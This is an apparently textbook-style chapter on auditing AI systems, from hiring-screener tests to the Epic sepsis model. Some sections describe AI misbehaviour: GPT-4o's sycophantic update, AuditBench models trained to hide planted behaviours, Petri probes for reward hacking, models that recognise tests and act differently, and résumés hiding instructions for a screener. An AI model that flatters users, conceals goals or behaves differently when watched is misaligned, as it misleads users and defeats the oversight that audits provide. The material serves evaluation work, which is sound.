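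The weakest grade determines the overall rating. Suppose the screener's integrator has excellent practices except that it has no plan for switching the product off if it causes harm. That topic is graded "lagging", so the whole product fails to meet baseline expectations. A company therefore can't make up for a serious gap with good paperwork elsewhere.

Under this rule, an integrator's entire product gets the lowest rating if the model's supplier refuses to explain how it collected the training data, because the assessor can't grade that topic. Three of the experts Kim and colleagues consulted suggested changes for products built on another company's model, such as adding integrators as a group or replacing some stages.

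Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already shut down, and they interviewed four of the firm's employees. The other was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. It was still in testing, and they interviewed seven people there.

The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would have missed. The firm had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. In one project, the developers had not consulted the intended users enough at the start, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". An end-user of the housing tool wanted to know how the model affected people afterwards but had no way to find out. Three successive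 teams had worked on that tool, and some knowledge about early decisions had been lost as the teams changed.

Kim and colleagues also presented the framework to six experts in auditing and governance. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn, though one thought it too general and others worried that different assessors would give different grades. The experts had only seen a presentation of about ten minutes, and none had used the framework.

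The trials leave half the method largely untested. Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, which an assessor needs to grade outcomes. They also used the first trial to develop the maturity matrix, so that trial was not an independent test. The results are reasonable evidence that structured interviews can uncover poor planning, but not that the framework would catch a technical fault such as the screener's scrambled résumés.

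### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An incident at OpenAI shows that a product can pass most of its checks and still be unfit to launch. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, not only flattering users but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of what went wrong.

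The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for responses that earned a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before launch | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally looked good |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
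| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| A launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI's numbers were favourable, but some of its experts were concerned about the model's tone and style. Nobody had explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

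The user trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed. People often like being agreed with, and the update had trained the model partly on their approval. A trial that measured approval again was therefore likely to favour the new model whether or not its answers had improved. An auditor should look for at least one measure that the developers did not use, directly or indirectly, as a training target.

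OpenAI had most of what it needed to catch the problem. In SMACTR's terms, it had a principle (its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy) and a known failure (staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related issues). But nobody had turned the guideline into a test that a new version had to pass.

Monitoring after launch revealed the problem within days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, and many people had used the faulty version by then.

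The company promised several changes to its launch process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version before the general release.
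- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to let qualitative evidence block a launch matters most because it addresses the decision that failed. A new sycophancy test would catch a repeat of this fault but not an unfamiliar one. OpenAI published these commitments a week after the launch, so its account cannot show whether it kept them.

### Who can stop a launch

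The main argument for internal audits is that they can happen before launch. Raji and colleagues point out that outsiders usually examine a product after it has affected people, and often see only its outputs. Employees can inspect the training data and unfinished versions while the design is still easy to change, and can recommend that the company abandon the product. Companies may also accept internal auditors more readily. One of Kim and colleagues' experts could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment.

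An obvious objection to internal audits is that the auditors are judging their own employer. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), an interview study with machine learning practitioners at six companies, reports that product teams earn credit for launching features, so they may see a risk review as a delay. One ethics analyst said of product teams that "they just want to launch the product". Some companies let teams choose whether to have a review.

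Raji and colleagues offer three replies. A fixed procedure makes it harder for internal auditors to adjust the method to suit the result. The documents internal auditors produce can later help external auditors, who are more independent. And internal audits have helped control risk in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, although Raji and colleagues note that those industries also have other required checks.

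These replies answer the worry about biased judgement fairly well, but they don't give the auditor any power. In the interview study, the people who assessed a risk sometimes had no authority to act on what they found. Specialists who worked outside the product teams were free of the pressure to launch, but they had to persuade those teams to make changes. At OpenAI, some of the experts voiced their doubts, and the company launched anyway.

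An internal audit therefore needs a rule about who decides whether the product launches. For the screener, the integrator could make the audit compulsory and have the lead auditor report to the board instead of the product manager. The lead auditor could block the launch if any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 had no tested remedy, or if an experienced tester raised a concern that nobody had investigated. The board could overrule the lead auditor, but only if it recorded its reasons in the product's history file, where a later auditor would find them.

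## Testing behaviour through inputs and outputs

Much of the evidence about a system's behaviour comes from giving it inputs and recording the outputs. Such tests show what a system does but reveal little about how it works. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes this limitation in most audits of online platforms.

### The main designs

| Design | What the auditor does | What it can show | Chief source of error |
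|---|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs | Submits two inputs that differ in one attribute | Whether that attribute changes the output | The inputs may differ in some other way as well |
| Simulated accounts | Runs programs that imitate users with different histories | How a platform responds to a user's behaviour | Real users have more complicated histories |
| Automated collection ("scraping") | Uses a program to save large numbers of public outputs, such as search results | What the public can see | The auditor controls very little, so the cause of a pattern is unclear |
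| Queries through an application programming interface (API) | Sends inputs to the model directly from a program | How the model responds to many controlled inputs | The finished product may behave differently |
| Donated data | Asks real users to share what the system showed them | What actual people received | Volunteers may differ from other users |

Scraping takes few resources and is common. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 audits, found that 30 used scraping and only 12 used simulated accounts. But Vecchione and colleagues point out that audit studies in the social sciences are experiments, whereas many algorithm audits are only observational. Suppose a program collects thousands of image results for "nurse" and 95% of them show women. The auditor can report the figure but can't tell how much of it comes from the ranking algorithm and how much from the photographs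 available on the web.

Simulated accounts give the auditor more control. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once so that one test could not affect the next, and ran the accounts from computers inside the country. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) first had its accounts search for and watch partisan channels. It then checked TikTok's recommendations to confirm that the platform had registered the intended political leaning before comparing the comments each account saw.

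A platform may not treat a simulated user's actions as the auditor expects, so the auditor needs to confirm how it does treat them. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and then examined data available under European privacy law. The data suggested that TikTok sometimes ignored the simulated accounts' explicit actions. An auditor who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that those actions make no difference for real users. The findings had changed significantly in three years, which is one reason to repeat such tests, though the work took about nine person-months.

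Donated data comes from real users, so it avoids artificial histories like that of a test account that watches only misinformation. Researchers who studied data donated by 347 TikTok users found that following accounts and liking videos quickly narrowed what people saw. But recruiting volunteers is expensive, as *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) notes, and the auditor cannot hold everything else in the volunteers' lives constant.

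The résumé screener has no public outputs to scrape. An outsider could ask rejected applicants to share their results, but submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in the trait being tested would show more clearly whether the screener discriminates.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The tests took place in April and May 2017, so the results are dated, but the design is still useful because it shows how the choice of test cases can hide a fault.

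Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, who made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of another benchmark, Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into "lighter" and "darker". Annotators judged gender from names, titles and appearance.

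| Group | Faces | Microsoft error rate | Face++ error rate | IBM error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The table's error rates are best read as the share of each group that the product misclassified, because only that reading is consistent with the group sizes and the other published rates. The paper instead defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of wrong answers among faces that received a given label.

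The overall rates hide the problem, and would have hidden it more on IJB-A, an older benchmark in which only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. If the error rate of IBM's product for each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate with IJB-A's mix of people would have been about 5% instead of 12%. Checking sex and skin type separately would also have missed part of the pattern, since Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

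The photographs from different countries varied in quality, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rates, from 23.8% to 36.0%, and every error Microsoft's product made on these portraits was on a darker-skinned woman.

The faces differed in many ways besides skin colour, so this was not a paired test. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that facial shape or styles of dress and grooming may have contributed. They also expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, which are less uniform than official portraits. The test measured how often products guessed gender wrongly, not how often they confused one person with another.

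Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* (2019) reports that the vendors had improved significantly by the time of a follow-up. The Gender Shades project has stopped distributing its original photographs because European privacy law now protects many of them. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, from the Algorithmic Justice League, offers the products' original outputs instead.

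### Recent paired tests of language models in hiring

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the traditional résumé experiment to 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 entry-level job postings from the United States. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

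GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave the same answer to both applicants in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.43. In a comparable field experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to large American employers and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

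Of the 13 models released later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models reversed the direction of the bias. They did not test this explanation, and they compared the later models with only one earlier model.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medical triage. They combined 12 basic profiles in each field with 40 pairs of names. The models either rated an application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision or ranked four applicants. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. None of the 36 planned comparisons across the three fields was significant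 after correction for multiple comparisons.

A null result is informative only if the test could have found a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and a disparity of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller disparity included zero. In hiring, they could rule out an effect as large as one reported in earlier research on charitable aid, but not a smaller effect. Their ranking results for lending and triage were less precise.

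A side experiment in their study shows how a paired test can go wrong. When the researchers reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the schedule had accidentally given those names weaker résumés. The difference fell to 0.01 points when the researchers compared the same résumés. Being listed first also improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, an effect about as large as any the researchers measured for race or sex.

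The two studies suggest that names alone now have a small effect on these models' hiring decisions. If a screener passed 40% of one group, a three-point gap would give an impact ratio of 37 ÷ 40, or about 0.93, well above the four-fifths threshold. But both studies used short, invented profiles and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where possible. Real résumés contain other signs of a person's background, such as schools and clubs, and real groups of applicants may have different qualifications. A model could therefore treat names equally and still fail the four-fifths rule when an employer uses it.

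### How many test cases an auditor needs

Suppose the screener's auditor wants to be able to detect a difference between pass rates of 40% and 32%, which is an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one if it is real. The second figure is the test's power. For two separate groups of applicants, the number needed in each is approximately

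n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.68] ÷ (0.40 − 0.32)² ≈ 560

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller differences require many more applications. Telling 40% from 36% takes about 2,300 applications per group.

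These samples are large enough to show that two pass rates differ, but it is harder to show that their ratio is below 0.8, as in the earlier impact-ratio example.

An audit with paired résumés needs far fewer cases because it compares each applicant with an almost identical one. Suppose the screener passes only the group A version in 10% of pairs and only the group B version in 2%. The gap is again eight points, but about 145 pairs are enough for the same power. The pairs should come from many résumés. If the auditor makes 145 pairs from 12 résumés by changing the names, the results may apply only to those 12. Gao and colleagues allowed for a similar problem by treating the four pairs for each job posting as a cluster when they calculated their intervals.

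Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor makes 36 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. The Bonferroni correction lowers this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, so they required a *p*-value below 0.0036, and two of the nine gaps in favour of Black names no longer counted as significant. Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences the auditor reports.

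Either correction makes real differences harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for 36 comparisons, the auditor would need about 1,170 applications per group instead of 560. An auditor can easily submit that many invented résumés, but an employer's records may not contain enough real applications. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, the employer would need 28,000 applicants in total to have even 560 from that group. An auditor with too few applications from a group should report that the test was inconclusive for that group, since readers could easily mistake the lack of a significant difference for a pass.

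Rare failures require even larger samples. By the calculation in the earlier red-team example, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Detecting a difference between two groups with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2% takes roughly 23,500 tests in each. Random sampling is often impractical at this scale, so auditors search deliberately for inputs likely to cause failures.

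### AI agents as auditors

AI agents now do much of this searching. A widely used tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It uses three models:

1. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether the model under test will approve a bad change to a program when its user insists.
2. An "auditor" model invents the scenario. It plays the user, simulates any software that the tested model tries to use, and adapts to the replies.
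3. A "judge" model reads the finished conversation and scores it for the behaviour in question.
4. Researchers read the most worrying conversations.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 ready-made scenarios. A related tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), focuses on one behaviour at a time. Its agents write many scenarios around that behaviour, run them all and report the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. To test the screener, an agent could write hundreds of résumés that hide instructions in different ways. The auditor would not need a judge model for this test because the screener already returns a number.

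One way to test an auditing agent is to give it models with known faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 such models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was also trained not to admit it. An agent that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue. Tools that inspected the model's internals helped less.

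The scoring was lenient in one respect, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the fault, with success averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Real faults might be harder still to find, because they may develop more diffusely than a behaviour deliberately trained in. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and much stronger models are now available. Every model had a planted fault, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would raise a false alarm.

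Bloom did better in a different kind of test. Gupta and colleagues instructed ordinary models to behave in ten unusual ways, and Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the original in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model already showed about as much as the altered one. But Bloom was given the behaviour to look for, whereas the agents in *AuditBench* had to work it out. Agents seem considerably better at measuring a suspected fault than at discovering an unknown one.

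How well judge models agree with people depends on the question:

- Gupta and colleagues compared scores for 40 conversations. The best judge had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, where 1 would mean the same order. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes, so other judges may do worse.
- For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge model decided whether 90 replies broke a specific rule. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time.
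- For *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), the task was to score 198 replies from 1 to 5. The correlation between judge and people was only 0.56 for how technical a reply was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. Individual people agreed with one another even less.

Judges therefore appear most reliable when the criterion is specific. An auditor should still have people grade a sample for each new criterion, because a judge whose grades match people's on broken rules may not match them on helpfulness.

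Even with a reliable judge, the result can depend on the auditor model's instructions. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking (here, cheating on an impossible programming task). When they gave the auditor model an existing program to use as inspiration, the average score in one pairing of auditor and tested model fell from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10. When they instead gave it records of the tested model's earlier behaviour, with a description of the test that produced them, the average in another pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1, and the description alone produced most of this increase.

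The tested models had not changed, so neither figure is a model's "true" rate of cheating. Each average came from about 20 conversations, but the largest differences are too big to dismiss as chance. Scores from such a tool are best used to compare models under identical settings, and an auditor should publish those settings with the results.

### Construct validity and real use

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its author claims it measures. A test of "racial bias" that changes only names measures a model's response to names. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that names can also suggest social class, but they did not check whether the models associated each name with the intended group.

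Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, checked whether models could identify the ethnic group each test résumé was meant to signal. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, varying the names, pronouns, memberships and descriptions of the applicant. Four models almost always identified the intended group in the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but did so in only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones. In most of the remaining cases, they answered that they could not tell. An auditor who found no gap between those two groups would therefore have learned little about how the models treat either.

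Keita and colleagues also had five models estimate a salary for each applicant. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, but those versions described the applicant with words such as "decisive", while the female versions used words such as "empathetic". The researchers then gave both sexes the same descriptions in 300 of the résumés. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

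A model may also detect that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for the names, and the models ranked them equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the researchers asked what such requests were for, the models classified 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% when the applications also differed in quality. Equal treatment of obviously identical applications is therefore poor evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

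Making a test more realistic helps, but it can also make the results harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter for implausible scenarios and rewrote many of the instructions. Claude models then said about half as often that they were being tested. Some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they missed opportunities that were less obvious in the more realistic scenarios. A lower score after such a change does not necessarily mean the model would behave better in real use.

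The surrounding text can also change a model's output. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements. Models favoured non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language and penalised them when it emphasised cultural fit. An audit that used a single advertisement could have found bias in either direction, depending on the wording.

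Tests through an API can also misrepresent the product that people use. A chat website may add hidden instructions, content filters and a memory of earlier conversations, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) explains. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports scores for how far models endorsed pseudoscience. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. Since the difference can go in either direction, an auditor can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

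To avoid many of these problems, the screener's auditor could take a random sample of real résumés from past applicants, with their permission, and pair them with job descriptions that employers had posted. The auditor would change only the name on each résumé, have someone check that the two versions otherwise matched, and submit them separately through the upload page that applicants use.

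## Testing the whole product after integration

Some faults appear only when a product's parts interact with each other or with users. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed research on audits that look for such faults. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added papers from their own collection, for a total of 4,259 documents, including 1,443 duplicates. They kept 58 that examined an AI system's connections as well as its model.

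About two-thirds of the 58 publications in the review propose an auditing method instead of applying an existing one, so there is little evidence yet about which methods work. The review also leaves out ISO and IEEE standards and most research from 2025 onwards.

Davis and colleagues identify three sites where integration happens. The faults and tests below are invented examples for the résumé screener.

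| Site | Typical fault | Test that exposes it | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between components of one system | The text extractor gives the model scrambled text | Send real files through the whole product and save the result of each step | The integrator's developers |
| Between a system and its setting | Recruiters never see rejected applicants, so nobody corrects a mistake | Run a trial in the employer's own hiring process, with planted errors | Recruiters and experts in hiring |
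| Between several AI systems | The employer's scheduling agent expects scores from 0 to 10, so it treats a score of 30 out of 100 as perfect | Run both systems together on the same applications | Managers and engineers from each company |

The 58 documents assess 33 different qualities, most often technical performance. Only three are specific to integration. Compatibility means the connected parts work together, for example by using matching software versions. Completeness means a process has everything it needs. For instance, a heart-disease model that uses a patient's country of origin needs a category for every relevant country. Oversight means particular people have clear authority over the system and exercise it. Compatibility appears in six of the documents, completeness in five and oversight in four. Some of the other documents measure only the model's accuracy and present it as the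 performance of the whole system.

### Faults between components

Suppose the screener's model passes 40% of applications with readable text and 5% of those with garbled text, whichever group the applicant belongs to. On readable text, its impact ratio is therefore 1.0. But the extractor reads 98% of group A's files correctly and only 70% of group B's, perhaps because many people in group B use a two-column template from the same careers service. The product's pass rates are:

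- Group A: 0.98 × 40% + 0.02 × 5% = 39.3%
- Group B: 0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 5% = 29.5%

The product's impact ratio is 29.5 ÷ 39.3, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold even though the model treats the groups equally.

Testing the extractor alone might not have revealed the problem. If two-thirds of the applicants are in group A, the extractor reads about 89% of all files correctly, and an engineer who doesn't break that figure down by group could easily accept it. A paired test could also miss the fault, because two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name have the same layout.

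An end-to-end test submits inputs where users would submit them and examines the product's final output. For the screener, the auditor would upload a random sample of each group's real résumés in their original format and compare the pass rates. To find the cause of a gap, the auditor can replace one step at a time. If replacing the extractor's output with hand-typed text raises group B's pass rate from 29.5% to 40%, and group A's only from 39.3% to 40%, the extractor caused the gap.

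With these figures, the product would reach a ratio of 0.8 if the extractor read about 76% of group B's files. But nearly a quarter of the group would still have a 5% chance of passing instead of 40%. The integrator would do better to send every doubtful file to a recruiter.

Another useful technique is fault injection, in which the auditor deliberately breaks something and checks how the rest of the product responds. Davis and colleagues list four common integration faults from aerospace, and each suggests a test for the screener:

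| Aerospace fault | What the auditor does to the screener | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Steps happen in the wrong order | Delays the extractor so that scoring could begin on unfinished text | The product waits for the full text |
| The safety margin is too small | Switches off the check for unreadable files | A later check still prevents an automatic rejection |
| The system doesn't alert the right people | Makes the model return no score | The recruiter sees that the score is missing, and an engineer receives an alert |
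| An unknown input produces an unexpected output | Uploads a photograph of a printed résumé | The product asks for another file or sends the application to a recruiter |

The auditor should run these tests on a separate copy of the product to avoid harming real applicants. Developers usually have to help because they control the connections between components and know what input each component requires.

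### The faults in Claude's infrastructure

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had gotten worse. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

The first began on August 5, when some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A user whose request was misrouted was likely to reach the same server on the next request, so some people had a much worse experience than others. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

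On August 25, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should have been very unlikely. An English answer might include a Thai word, and computer code might contain obvious errors.

The third fault affected how Claude chooses each token, which it does by calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking among the likeliest. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token because parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the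 bug appeared depended on details such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the changes on small groups of users first. It says these checks missed the decline because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and the evaluations were too noisy. It adds that each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

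An overall score can hide a fault like the misrouting. Suppose a model solves 80% of test tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls only to 79.84%. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, an auditor would need about 980,000 tasks before the change and as many after it to detect that drop reliably, but only about 80 on each type of server to detect the gap between them. An auditor should therefore find out which routes a request can take through a product and test each one separately.

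Anthropic corrected the configuration error on September 2 and completed most of the other fixes by September 16. It also promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality tests on the live service. The only detailed account of the incident is Anthropic's own. A company that had built a product on Claude could have measured the decline in its own results but could not have traced it to a server or compiler.

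### The Epic sepsis model

The same model can perform differently in different settings because people use it differently. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model that regularly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Patients with sepsis do better with early treatment. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

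*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. It measured the model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect ones 1. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

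Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospital stays. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 (67%) of these cases. It still produced alerts for 6,971 stays, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly from clinicians.

Epic's figures differ from Michigan's because the two defined sepsis and its onset differently. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. This trained the model to predict cases that clinicians had already recognised.

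Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied the effect of timing on 77,582 stays at Michigan:

| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before staff ordered tests or treatment for suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

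The model looks strong in the first row and slightly worse than chance in the last. Signs of treatment came before the formal definition of sepsis in about 85% of cases, so staff already suspected sepsis when the model made many of its apparently successful predictions. Early prediction is also harder because the model had less data before treatment. But a warning is most useful then, and an auditor who didn't know when staff normally act could have chosen the wrong row.

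Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's objections to the 2021 study. The company said the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had used a different definition of sepsis and had failed to mention two earlier studies. The calibration objection has some merit, but Kamran and colleagues note that Michigan's alert threshold was within the range Epic recommended. The study therefore tested a configuration that a hospital could reasonably have chosen.

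Conditions at a hospital can also affect the result. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the same Michigan institute, reports that the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses were receiving too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

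Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a current international definition of sepsis. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when the company developed the original. Hospitals can also adjust the new model using their own past patients' data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment.

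The new version was better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The range fell slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more patients than it intended.

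Even the improved model produces many false alarms. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The model also isn't reliable in the first hour of a patient's visit without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition before a reliable score was available. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

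A trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, suggests that changing working practices can make even a weak model useful. According to ContagionLive, researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to a group whose clinicians and pharmacists received Epic's alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours under standard care. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. The trial took place before MetroHealth adopted the new version in October 2023, so it must have used the original model.

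The trial involved one emergency department and can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of notifying the pharmacist. But it measured whether patients get better care when staff use the product, which is what a hospital most needs to know.

### Staged trials

A staged trial exposes a product to real conditions gradually. It often begins with a silent trial, in which the product processes real cases but nobody sees or acts on its output. The screener could score an employer's applicants for two months while recruiters decided as usual. The auditor could then identify applicants whom the recruiters invited to interview but the screener would have rejected.

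A silent trial can't show how people will react to the output, so in the next stage a small group uses the product. One department might work with the screener for three months while a second recruiter reads a random sample of the rejected applications. The integrator should decide beforehand what would stop the trial, such as finding that more than 5% of the applicants in the sample were qualified. If the results are good, more departments can start using the product.

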